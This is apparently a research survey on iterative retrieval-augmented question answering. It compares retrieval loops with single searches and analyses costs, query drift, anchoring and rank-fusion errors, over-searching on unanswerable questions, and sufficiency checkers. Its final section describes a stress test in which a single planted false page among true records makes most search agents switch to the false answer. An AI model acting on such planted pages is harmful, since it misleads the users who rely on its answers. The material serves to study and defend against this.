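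That conclusion is too strong, because the loop also gave models more room to reason. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens when it had all the passages, little more than the answer itself, but 449 in the loop, including the partial answers. Telling the models to reason step by step over the same passages cut the loop's lead by about four-fifths, from 25.6 points to 3.9 for GPT-4o, from 16.4 to 3.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 12.8 to 2.9 for its version with reasoning. The remaining lead amounts to 34 to 46 more correct answers on 1,186 questions.

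Something other than the amount of writing probably explains the rest of the loop's advantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more when reasoning over the fixed passages than in the loop, but scored 3 points lower. Astaraki and colleagues think the loop helps a model focus on one hop at a time. The loop may also have found useful passages that were not in the fixed set, such as one giving another name for a compound. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

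Six of the other eight models are reasoning models, and they still scored 5 to 14 points higher with the loop than with the passages. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning also gained 10 points from the explicit instruction, so the instruction might have closed much of the gap for those six too.

The loop also did worse on some questions, which the average doesn't show. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only with the loop, but its overall gain was 2.7 points, so it answered about 11% of the questions correctly from the passages but not with the loop. Models also got some questions wrong in the loop that they had answered correctly from memory, without documents. Mistral Large got 14.1% of such questions wrong, compared with an average of 6.7% across models and a low of 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

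### How the chemistry loop failed

Astaraki and colleagues also classified the failures, using only questions that each model could not answer from memory. The table compares accuracy on runs with and without three of these failures.

| Failure | What happened | Accuracy with the failure | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | The loop never found evidence for at least one hop. | 49.2% | 77.9% |
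| Distractor latch | The searches settled on a similar but wrong family of compounds. | 30.9% | 84.8% |
| Stopping too early | The model answered after fewer searches than there were hops, without enough evidence. | 61.5% | 74.2% (well-timed stops) |

These gaps probably overstate the harm the failures cause, since hard questions make both the failures and wrong answers more likely. Failure rates also varied by model. Mistral Large latched onto the wrong compounds on 24.2% of questions and GPT-5 on 11.1%. GPT-5 was the most likely to stop too early on questions with three or four hops, and its answers after one search were right only about 64% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered after one search mostly on easier questions, and those answers were right about 79% of the time.

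The most common failure occurred after retrieval. In 87.3% of wrong answers, the retrieved text contained the correct answer, but the model named a different compound, gave a vague description or merged several compounds into one. The rate of this failure was 58.6% even when the loop had found evidence for every hop. More searching can't fix this error because the model already has the evidence.

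The fixed passages had no distractors, so nothing in them should have competed with the right answer. The loop's success against them therefore doesn't show how it would handle sources that contradict each other.

### Which kinds of question benefit

Some multi-hop questions are bridge questions, which leave out an intermediate name, as the Lost Gravity question does. Others are comparison questions, which name everything they compare. Answering "Which film came out first, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*?" requires two facts, but a single search can look for both films.

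In *Beyond Static Retrieval*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested repeated retrieval on bridge and comparison questions, using GPT-4o-mini and several GraphRAG systems, which organize a collection as a network or tree so that a search can follow connections between documents. Answers to bridge questions improved the most. One such question concerned a roller coaster now at Six Flags Great America and asked at which intersection its former home was located. A single search found that the coaster, the Little Dipper, had come from Kiddieland Amusement Park, but nothing about the park's location. With IRCoT, a repeated-retrieval method, the same system also found a document that placed the park at North Avenue and First Avenue. Answers to comparison questions improved little and sometimes got slightly worse, which Guo and colleagues attribute to noise from the extra retrieval.

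The size of the gain also differed between datasets. Adding IRCoT to one of the systems, HippoRAG2, raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 35.5% to 40.3% on MuSiQue and from 60.7% to 66.8% on another multi-hop dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 58.1% to 59.5% on HotpotQA. On PopQA, whose questions need a single fact, four existing iterative methods all scored within a point of the original system's F1. Most of the benefit came by the second round, as it had for Shao and colleagues.

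In these tests, the loop often worked by moving documents up the ranking. A single HippoRAG2 search placed about 95% of the needed documents in its top 100 but only 74% in its top five. The loop raised the top-five share to 79%. Giving the model a very long list instead lowered accuracy, because the irrelevant documents did more harm than the extra evidence did good.

Repeated retrieval can make answers to simple questions worse. Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Answers*, wrote 1,000 questions about a collection of more than 40,000 government documents and sorted them into four levels. Finding the evidence requires reasoning only at levels 3 and 4. Qwen3-32B answered the questions, and a model judge scored the answers out of 100.

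| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, five passages | 89.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| Plain loop | 86.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Improved loop | 91.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| One larger search | 90.0 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| One larger search with a filter | 92.0 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |

The plain loop lost about 3 points on the easier levels and gained 5 and 10.5 on the harder ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to "query drift", in which the model rewrites a good question into a worse one. For example, a user who had left a job three years earlier asked about recovering housing fund contributions, and the model searched for the conditions for withdrawing from the fund. The improved loop also searches with the user's original wording in the first round, which made up the losses. It also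 lets the model delete irrelevant passages, which helped most on the harder levels.

The larger single search did about as well as the improved loop, so the gain on hard questions in this collection didn't require several rounds. The single search filled a fixed context budget with relevant passages, and rules removed those whose year, place or names didn't match the question. Combining the two approaches did worse than the improved loop alone. In a separate test where the evidence was incomplete, the model searched again 95% of the time when the context held 3,000 tokens but only 25% of the time when it held 12,000. A long first result can therefore make the model less likely to run the follow-up search that the loop depends on.

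### A tie that hides large differences

Newer models don't necessarily make retrieval loops better overall. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that used Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 120 questions about 46,709 documents from Ming and Qing government archives. One system turned each question into several queries, searched with all of them at once and passed on the best 15 passages. The other was a search agent that received five passages per search and decided when to stop. Claude Opus 4.8 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

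The agent averaged 4.21 and the fixed system 4.12, a difference well within chance. The agent did better on 41 questions, the fixed system did better on 44, and they tied on 35. Without any documents, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.31, so searching at all mattered far more than the search method.

On 18 of the 120 questions, the agent retrieved the document with the answer only after the first round. It led the other system by an average of 0.54 points on these questions, or 9.7 points in total. Its lead over all 120 questions was 11.0 points, so the two systems were almost exactly level on the other 102. The comparison somewhat favours the agent because it selects questions where the agent's extra searches succeeded, but it fits the idea that extra rounds help mainly by supplying evidence the first search missed.

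One question was about an edict relayed "on the ninth day of the fifth month". The relevant document was split into two passages. The fixed system kept only one passage per document, and it kept the one without the edict, so it answered that no record existed. The agent found the same passage in its third search, then put the date back into its query and found the right one in its fourth. A fixed system that could keep both passages might also have succeeded.

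The other question was how much customs revenue was actually transferred to Fujian, and the correct answer was 340,000 taels (a tael is a unit of silver). The agent changed its query from the final total to the amount allocated, found a later, separate transfer, and stopped after two searches. It then added three transfers together and answered 1,100,000 taels. The fixed system had the right document and a second that confirmed it, and answered correctly.

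Each system does better on some questions, so choosing between their answers improves the results. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read both answers with their cited passages and pick the better one or declare a tie. This method averaged 4.36, significantly better than the agent alone, but it requires running both systems on every question.

### What the extra rounds cost

Each new round makes the model read again. If every search adds $p$ tokens of passages and the model rereads all of them each time, then $T$ rounds require

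$$p + 2p + \dots + Tp = \frac{p\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

input tokens. Five rounds therefore take 15 times as many as one round, not five times. The chemistry loop limited this growth by dropping most of the older passages. It showed the model at most 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 passages over five rounds, a total of 70 instead of 150. The models still wrote nearly seven times as many tokens on average in the loop as they did with all the right passages. Running the loop on all 1,186 questions cost about $40 with DeepSeek R1 and $140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, or roughly 3 and 12 cents per question.

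*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline that rewrote each query and reranked the results. The tests used more ordinary tasks: general questions, finance questions, a grammar forum and fact-checking. Averaged over the datasets, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. Its total cost was up to 3.6 times as high.

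Ferrazzi and colleagues found that the agent did better than the pipeline at rewriting queries but worse at refining its list of results. They scored how well each system placed the relevant documents in its top ten, on a scale from 0 to 100. For query rewriting, the agent averaged 55.6 and the pipeline 52.8. For refining results, which they compared on two of the datasets, the agent scored 43.9 and the pipeline 49.5. The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and when it did, on average 53% of the documents it got back were the same as before.

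The loop added so little here partly because of the type of question. These datasets average 1.2 to 2.6 relevant documents per question, and none was designed around questions with a missing link. Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in general and suggest adding a reranker to the agent.

### Which errors extra rounds can remove

In terms of the error formula for a single pass, extra rounds mainly raise P(S), the share of questions for which the model has sufficient evidence. If the model's two error rates stay the same, raising that share by $\Delta S$ lowers the share of wrong answers by

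$$\Delta S \times \big(P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{not }S) - P(\text{wrong}\mid S)\big)$$

Suppose extra rounds raise S by 15 percentage points, the share of the Taiwanese questions whose key document was retrieved late. At the error rates Joren and colleagues measured, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of wrong answers would then fall by 5 points and GPT-4o's by only 0.4. The gain is even smaller when the question names everything the search needs, because the first search has probably already found the evidence.

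The chemistry study shows that a loop can also lower the other error rate, P(wrong | S), which is the rate of wrong answers when the evidence is sufficient. When the models were given all the right passages, every question had sufficient evidence, so the 31% average error rate was due entirely to how the models used it. A loop lowered that rate, but in the three models tested, step-by-step reasoning produced most of the improvement without another search. Distracting passages retrieved by the loop can also raise this rate, as Mistral Large's lost answers suggest.

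None of these comparisons tested repeated retrieval on sources that disagree. If the 2023 article about Argentina and the 2026 match report are both in the context, P(S) cannot rise further, and another round can help only if it finds evidence of which article is out of date.

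## How errors build up over rounds of retrieval

A retrieval loop can go wrong even when all its sources agree, because each round builds on what earlier rounds found. If the first round identifies the wrong person, the second retrieves that person's birthplace, and the answer is wrong even though the passage is accurate.

### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose a question takes four steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the answer, the system answers correctly only

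$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66$$

of the time. With eight steps, the figure is 43%.

In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 967 four-step questions without giving them any documents. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where that number is how many ways there are to choose three people from seven. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. The models chose from four options for each whole question, and also for each step with the earlier answers filled in. The table gives the percentage they got right when reasoning step by step, and its "product" column multiplies the four step scores.

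| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

All three models score 5 to 7 points higher than the product of their step scores. Guessing could explain this, since a model that has gone wrong still picks the right option a quarter of the time. That would raise GPT-5.4 from 66% to about 75%. The step scores may also include errors carried over from earlier steps, and multiplying them would then count those errors twice.

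The fourth and last step was hard mainly in itself, though errors inherited from earlier steps added to the difficulty. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, they got this step wrong 28.3% of the time if they had the correct earlier answers and 33.0% if they relied on their own.

Each step in a retrieval loop also needs a successful search. In *DeFT-RAG*, Kang and Li (2026) counted how often GPT-4o-mini received every passage it needed to answer 1,000 MuSiQue questions. The loops they compared include Self-Ask, in which the model asks itself follow-up questions. DeFT-RAG is their own system.

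| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 46% | 7% | 1% |
| IRCoT | 76% | 37% | 7% |
| Self-Ask | 83% | 41% | 14% |
| DeFT-RAG | 76% | 46% | 18% |

The loops found far more than a single search, but their success rate fell faster with each added hop than the multiplication rule predicts. IRCoT found everything for 76% of two-hop questions, which corresponds to about 87% per hop. At that rate, it would find everything for 66% of three-hop questions and 58% of four-hop questions, but it did so for only 37% and 7%. The individual hops must therefore be harder in longer chains. The chemistry study also suggests this, since 13 of the 21 questions that no model solved with the loop had four hops.

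Kang and Li describe several ways a step goes wrong. Some systems plan all their sub-questions before searching. Asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, one such system planned to look up the composer's label and never searched for the guitarist. Another run searched for the city where "the performer" formed a band before identifying the performer. DeFT-RAG avoids such plans by writing one sub-question at a time, with every name filled in.

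### When a later round can repair an earlier one

The 66% figure assumes that the system never returns to a wrong step. Let $p$ be the chance that a step is right the first time, $d$ the chance that the system notices a wrong step, and $r$ the chance that a second attempt succeeds. The chance that the step ends up right is then

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,r$$

If $p$ is 0.9, $d$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.9, each step ends up right 94.5% of the time, and all four steps end up right 80% of the time. If the system never notices its errors, or every second attempt repeats them, the chance that all four are right stays at 66%.

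A system can notice an error most easily when a search returns nothing useful. *STRIDE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop that records each failed query and requires the next attempt to use different wording. But a search for the wrong thing often returns plenty of results. If a question is about the film *Lincoln* and the system searches for Abraham Lincoln, it will find many passages about the president and record no failure. STRIDE tries to prevent this by planning in general terms (film, source book, author) before it fills in any names.

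Another approach is to check every intermediate conclusion. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a question on which an ordinary retrieval loop pursued the wrong television network, ran the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. A system that used a trained model to score each step caught the mistake and changed course. This single example doesn't show how often such checks work.

Even when a system notices the problem, searching again may be unable to fix it. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), searching again raised accuracy by 8.6% or 25.3%, depending on the method, when the first search had missed the right passage. Accuracy hardly changed (−0.5%) when the first search had found the expected passage but the passage didn't state the needed fact. The expected passage lacked the needed fact in 27.3% of all hops, and the rest of the collection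 often lacked it too.

### Queries that drift

Lin and colleagues found that a loop can make a good question worse by rewriting it. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, measured how such a change grows from one round to the next. They took questions from six datasets and automatically generated six variants of each, including casual wording and spelling mistakes. People also reworded 600 of the questions, twice each.

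The researchers ran these questions through two retrieval loops, using Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ-32B. DRAGIN searches when the model's word probabilities suggest uncertainty, and Search-o1 lets the model write queries as it reasons. At each hop, they compared the queries from the reworded and original questions using a similarity score, which is close to 1 when the two queries have the same meaning.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the queries became less similar with each hop, and more searches returned none of the needed documents. Human rewordings caused a steeper decline in later hops than automatic variants did. The table follows QwQ-32B on a question that names two films, *Harvest: 3,000 Years* and *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert*, and asks which of them has the director with the earlier date of birth.

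| Hop | Searched for, from the original question | Searched for, from the reworded question | Similarity | Found a needed document (original / reworded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The director of *Priscilla* | The same, without a comma in the title | 0.99 | Yes / Yes |
| 2 | The director of *Harvest* | The same | 1.00 | Yes / Yes |
| 3 | The year in which the director of *Harvest* was born | The director of *Harvest* again | 0.85 | Yes / No |
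| 4 | The year in which Giuliano Carnimeo was born | The director of *Harvest*, now described as a Korean film | 0.13 | Yes / No |

By the fourth hop, the model was looking for a Korean film, although *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is Ethiopian. The original wording also produced a mistaken fourth query, about Giuliano Carnimeo, who directed neither film. That query counts as a success only because its results included a needed document.

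With Search-o1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 63.4% to 50.6% when the questions contained spelling errors. In up to 55% of cases, human rewordings also changed whether QwQ-32B searched at all.

Drift explains only part of the loss. Across the human rewordings, queries less similar to the original tended to fail more often to find a needed document, with a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and failure (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation between failed searches and lost accuracy was weaker, with a magnitude of 0.20. Some rewordings may also have changed the question. The one in the table began "Who was born first director of", which seems to ask for a person instead of a film.

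### Holding on to a wrong first guess

A retrieval loop can also keep going in the wrong direction. In *NoteVQA*, Jiang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 252 questions that users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese image-sharing platform, had asked about their own photos. The topics include pets, plants, health and the authenticity of jewellery. Qwen3.5-397B answered each question once without search and once as an agent that could search for text and images and open web pages.

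Search corrected 33 wrong answers but made 28 right ones wrong, so accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 37.7%. In ten other comparisons using questions with images, the same kind of agent gained 14 to 43 points. Search may not have caused all 61 changes, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

A model judge then attributed 111 of the agent's 157 wrong runs to confirmation or anchoring loops. In these runs, the agent often adopted a wrong hypothesis early and used later searches to support it, without looking for evidence against it. Of the 28 answers that search made wrong, 21 were in this group.

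The judge was another copy of Qwen3.5-397B, and Jiang and colleagues don't report checking its labels against human ones. Only about 2 of the agent's 1,623 web searches (0.12%) and 19 of its 334 page visits (5.69%) produced useful evidence. An agent that finds nothing relevant will probably keep its first guess whether or not it tries to confirm that guess. Jiang and colleagues also caution that the number of searches can't establish why a run failed.

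Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran a more controlled experiment that separates the effect of earlier failures from the lack of evidence. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, each world with a known answer. They gave an agent a record of ten steps along a dead end, then allowed it up to 12 more calls to search or open documents. For comparison, they gave the same agent a neutral record of the same length and structure. They counted the agent as changing course if at least one search returned mostly documents from the productive line of inquiry.

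With the neutral record, eight of the nine models always changed course. With the dead-end record, how often they did so fell by 3.6 to 8 percentage points for five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, by 15 points for Claude Opus 5, by 17.4 for GLM-5 and by 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. It did not change for MiniMax M2.5. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. Most of these models could therefore leave a dead end when a better path was easy to find, which was seldom the case in the photo questions.

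How much a bad start matters also depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) examines where failed runs by deep research agents became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, most failures came from errors in early exploration. On the FRAMES and GAIA benchmarks, they came more often from later tool use or from combining the findings. The paper proposes starting several independent searches from different hypotheses, so that one bad guess doesn't decide the outcome.

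### Losing evidence that a search has already found

A system may run six searches that return ten passages each, but pass only ten passages to the model that writes the answer. Something has to choose those ten. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by its position in every list that contains it:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{59 + r_i(d)}$$

Here $r_i(d)$ is the rank of passage $d$ in list $i$. A passage that comes first in only one list scores 1/60 ≈ 0.017, less than a passage that comes tenth in two lists, which scores 2/69 ≈ 0.029. The rule gives extra weight to repetition, much as models do when a claim appears twice in their context.

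That is a poor assumption for multi-hop questions. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. The page about her husband, Thomas Lincoln, shares few words with the question, and usually only one search finds such a page. Fusion dropped it in favour of passages that several searches had returned.

The researchers ran four agents, all using 7-billion-parameter models, on 1,500 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. They compared fusion with round-robin merging, which takes the top passage from each list in turn, then the next one from each, regardless of whether a passage appears in more than one list. In 18.6% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13.9% on HotpotQA, fusion ended the search without a key passage that round-robin merging had kept.

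With fusion, the share of questions for which the model received every key passage peaked after two or three searches, then fell by 10.9 points for IRCoT on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by 5.6 points for another agent, ReAct, on HotpotQA. With round-robin, the share kept rising.

Queries that nearly repeated earlier ones caused the declines. They made up 28% of follow-up searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22% on HotpotQA. More than 80% of the passages they returned had already appeared, and they found almost no new key passages. But the fusion step counted each repeated list as further support for the familiar passages. When the researchers left those lists out of the fusion, the two declines shrank to 0.3 and 1.5 points.

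Replacing fusion with round-robin improved the evidence much more than the answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of complete contexts rose from 50.5% to 59.3%, but exactly correct answers rose only from 30.1% to 31.6%. On HotpotQA, complete contexts rose from 52.0% to 60.2% and correct answers from 39.6% to 40.6%. The main limit was the small model that wrote the answers, which was right on only about half of the questions even when given only the key passages. A stronger model might benefit more from the evidence that fusion discards.

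When a query nearly repeats an earlier one, DetouR instead searches for pages that the retrieved pages link to. It also favours linked passages when it fills the context. This raised the share of correct answers to 35.6% and 42.0% without extra searches. The gain was small on live web search, where results rarely keep their links.

Keeping every passage avoids this loss but makes the context long, and the model can then fail to use evidence already in it. In one of Kang and Li's examples, the question was where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of the album *Darlings* formed a band. IRCoT had all the necessary passages in its context and wrote that the band was based in Toronto. But it then used a passage about Greyhound in Philadelphia and answered with that city's terminal.

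One remedy is to keep a short record of what the system has found. DeFT-RAG stores each sub-question with its answer in a table, and the model writes its final answer from that table. In *Finding What Matters* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model updates an index of key names and relations after every round, while keeping the full passages. Removing the index from both searching and answering lowered scores on four multi-hop datasets by more than 8%.

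### Searching when no search can help

When a question has no answer, repeated retrieval may lead a model to answer it anyway. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this at Apple with 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable and paired with answerable ones of similar subject and length. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi K2, answered the questions with and without a search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question.

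Answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions that a model got right. Abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which it declined to give a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking what the user meant. The table shows averages over the nine models, in percent.

| Type of question | Unanswerable example | Answer accuracy, without → with search | Abstention accuracy, without → with search |
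|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 |
| All | | 55.5 → 68.8 | 54.7 → 47.7 |

Search made the models better at answering but worse at abstaining, though the second effect is less general than the averages suggest. The smallest models varied most, and one of them, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5% on abstention. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi K2 improved slightly. (The nine individual figures without search average 53.6%, not the reported 54.7%.) The gain in answer accuracy was much more consistent, at about 13 points with or without Hermes.

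GPT-4o-mini, which graded the responses, agreed with human graders 84% of the time, so small differences between models are hard to trust. An answer key can also go out of date. The answerable question paired with the 2030 World Cup question asks where the last World Cup took place, and its reference answer, Qatar, has been wrong since the 2026 tournament.

To find out when further searches stop helping, Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Answer accuracy jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. Abstention accuracy kept falling and costs kept rising. They measured cost as

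$$\frac{\text{output tokens} + 0.25 \times \text{input tokens} + 500 \times \text{searches}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{correct abstentions}}$$

Across the nine models, search doubled this figure from 382 to 765. For o4-mini's deep research version, it was about 38,900. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also nearly tripled the cost, with little change in accuracy. Answer accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and abstention accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.4%.

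### What the search returns

The quality of the collection affected how long the models searched more than how well they answered. Xie and colleagues gave six of the models four different sources:

| Source | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
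| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

With the noisy collection, the models kept searching and cost 3.6 times as much, but their answers were almost as accurate. Using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia lowered their accuracy by only 0.3 points, so not many of the questions can have depended on recent facts. This test would therefore reveal little about harm from outdated sources.

The models abstained more often when the search returned negative evidence, meaning documents that indicate a question has no answer. A model judge labeled the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions as either negative or positive, with positive ones seeming to support an answer. The six models abstained on 16% to 20% of questions when all the evidence was positive and on 89% to 99% when all of it was negative.

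Negative documents, which indicate that a question has no known answer, made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned, because people mostly write about what is known. A model that finds no answer can then wrongly conclude that it hasn't searched enough. Negative documents may not have caused the abstentions, since questions that attract them may be easier to recognize as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, average abstention accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the added documents ranked too low or were outweighed by the many positive ones.

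Prompts worked better. Telling the models that they could abstain raised abstention accuracy to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%. Answer accuracy fell by less than 2 points in both cases, and the cost fell too. The models still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

A system can use a separate checker, rather than the model that writes the answer, to decide whether it has enough evidence. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to read the question and the evidence gathered so far, then either mark the evidence as sufficient or name what is missing. For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", a system might find that Chris Columbus directed the film. The checker would then report that Columbus's country of birth is missing,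 and the system would add that phrase to the original question for the next search. Keeping the original question in every query also limits drift from the question.

To train the checker, the researchers ran the loop on training questions, saved the evidence after each round, and had GPT-4o-mini label whether that evidence was sufficient. The checker may use only the evidence, not its own memory. A separate step selects relevant sentences from each new document to keep the context short. Llama-3-8B writes the answer after at most four rounds.

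On HotpotQA, this system gave exactly correct answers to 43.3% of questions, compared with 27.5% without the checker and 39.2% with an untrained one. Most of the benefit therefore came from having an explicit check, even an untrained one. The experiment can't show whether the check helped by deciding when to stop or by describing what to search for next, because removing the checker removes both. On TriviaQA, where one article is often enough, the full system scored 72.0%, only 1.3 points above an earlier system that also checks whether to continue.

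The checker wrongly classified the evidence as insufficient in 31.60% of cases and as sufficient in 6.44%. Li and colleagues counted evidence as sufficient if the system had retrieved every needed document, but the checker received only the selected sentences. Some of the "insufficient" classifications they counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

This caution makes sense when a question has an answer, because an unnecessary search takes a little time, while stopping too soon can mean missing the answer. Accuracy rose over the first few rounds and then levelled off. The full system took 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 0.4 for a single search.

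The same caution would not help with Apple's unanswerable questions. The checker would keep reporting a gap until the rounds ran out, and the system would then answer anyway. DeFT-RAG also writes an answer when it reaches its six-step limit. Li and colleagues, and Kang and Li, tested their systems only on questions that have answers, so neither study measured abstention. To prevent over-searching, a stopping rule would also need to recognize when further searches are unlikely to close the gap, and let the system report that instead of answering.

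DeFT-RAG's results suggest that judging sufficiency is hard to learn. The system uses a model with 4 billion parameters for several yes-or-no decisions. Kang and Li scored each decision by how well the model's probabilities separated yes cases from no cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MuSiQue, training raised the score for judging whether a single search was enough from 0.850 to 0.933, but raised the score for judging whether the facts gathered so far were enough only from 0.903 to 0.904. Both checkers also judge only whether the evidence answers the question, so a false passage that appears to answer it could end the search.

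## Repeated retrieval when the sources contradict each other

A false passage that appears to answer the question ends many searches early. The clearest evidence comes from *DRNoise* (2026), in which agents attempt 100 research tasks twice, once with only true documents about the task and once with the same documents plus one page that states a wrong answer. Agents can search at each of up to 100 steps, so they have plenty of opportunity to resolve the contradiction if further retrieval alone could do so.

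### One false page among true records

One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from a directory of vendor codes, a list of certificate expiry dates, and the due and arrival times of the shipments. The answer is Brindle Components. Combining separate records from the accounts department and the delivery gate gives the same answer. The added page, a short trade-magazine review, contradicts the records by naming Orison Fabrication.

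The other tasks have the same structure. They ask agents to do things such as pick a date, rank candidates or add up costs, and they come in ten groups of ten. People wrote the documents for the test, so a model cannot know the answers from its training. Each search covers the task's own records, about 16 on average, and a large background collection, and returns five documents.

The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. The last column is the share of tasks that a model answered correctly without the false page but answered with the false page's value when that page was included.

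| Model | Right without the false page | Right with it | Drop (points) | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 87.7 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 61.3 |

The four strong models lost between 66 and 88 points. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 did equally well without the false page, but MiMo switched much more often, so skill at the task does not reliably predict resistance to the false page. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points because it had few right answers to lose.

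Any wrong answer to a yes-or-no question matches the false page, which could inflate the last column, but only ten of the tasks are yes-or-no questions. In the single GPT-5.4 run that the researchers analysed most closely, the model changed its answer on at least 62 of the 71 other tasks it had got right. The problem isn't specific to one agent design, since GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% inside MiroFlow, a different research framework.

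### What the agent had found when it answered

In the closely analysed run, GPT-5.4 got 81 tasks right without the false page in the collection and 12 with it. In the search logs, all 100 searches with the false page present returned both that page and at least one true record, so the drop can't be explained by the model never seeing true evidence.

However, the agent searched less when the false page was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. The share of runs in which it found a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. It switched to the false answer on 68 tasks, and had found a complete chain in only 10 of them.

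Even without the false page, GPT-5.4 gave 81 correct answers but had a complete chain in only 45 runs. It must often have answered from partial evidence, perhaps by joining pieces of the two chains. Partial evidence was usually enough when the collection contained nothing false. The model already tended to stop before it had all the evidence, and the false page let it stop sooner.

Stopping early doesn't explain every failure, as three runs that the researchers read in detail make clear:

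- One task asked for a code name. The agent searched twice, got the same five documents both times, and gave the false answer. Nothing it had seen contradicted that answer. Without the false page, it had searched four times and answered correctly.
- Another task asked for a branch whose battery storage was online in June. A retrieved record listed the battery at the false page's branch as under maintenance. The agent named that branch anyway.
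- In a supplier task, the agent searched nine times, compared with five without the false page. By the seventh search it had records showing that the right supplier met every condition, and that the false page's supplier had a shipment due at 11:30 that arrived at 12:06. The late delivery came up again in the ninth search. The agent still chose the late supplier.

In the last two runs, the context already contained the evidence against the false answer, so the agent didn't need to find more. The researchers chose these runs to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the runs can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

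### Better instructions and complete evidence

The researchers then tried to recover the lost answers by changing GPT-5.4's instructions or its evidence. Every condition in the table included the false page.

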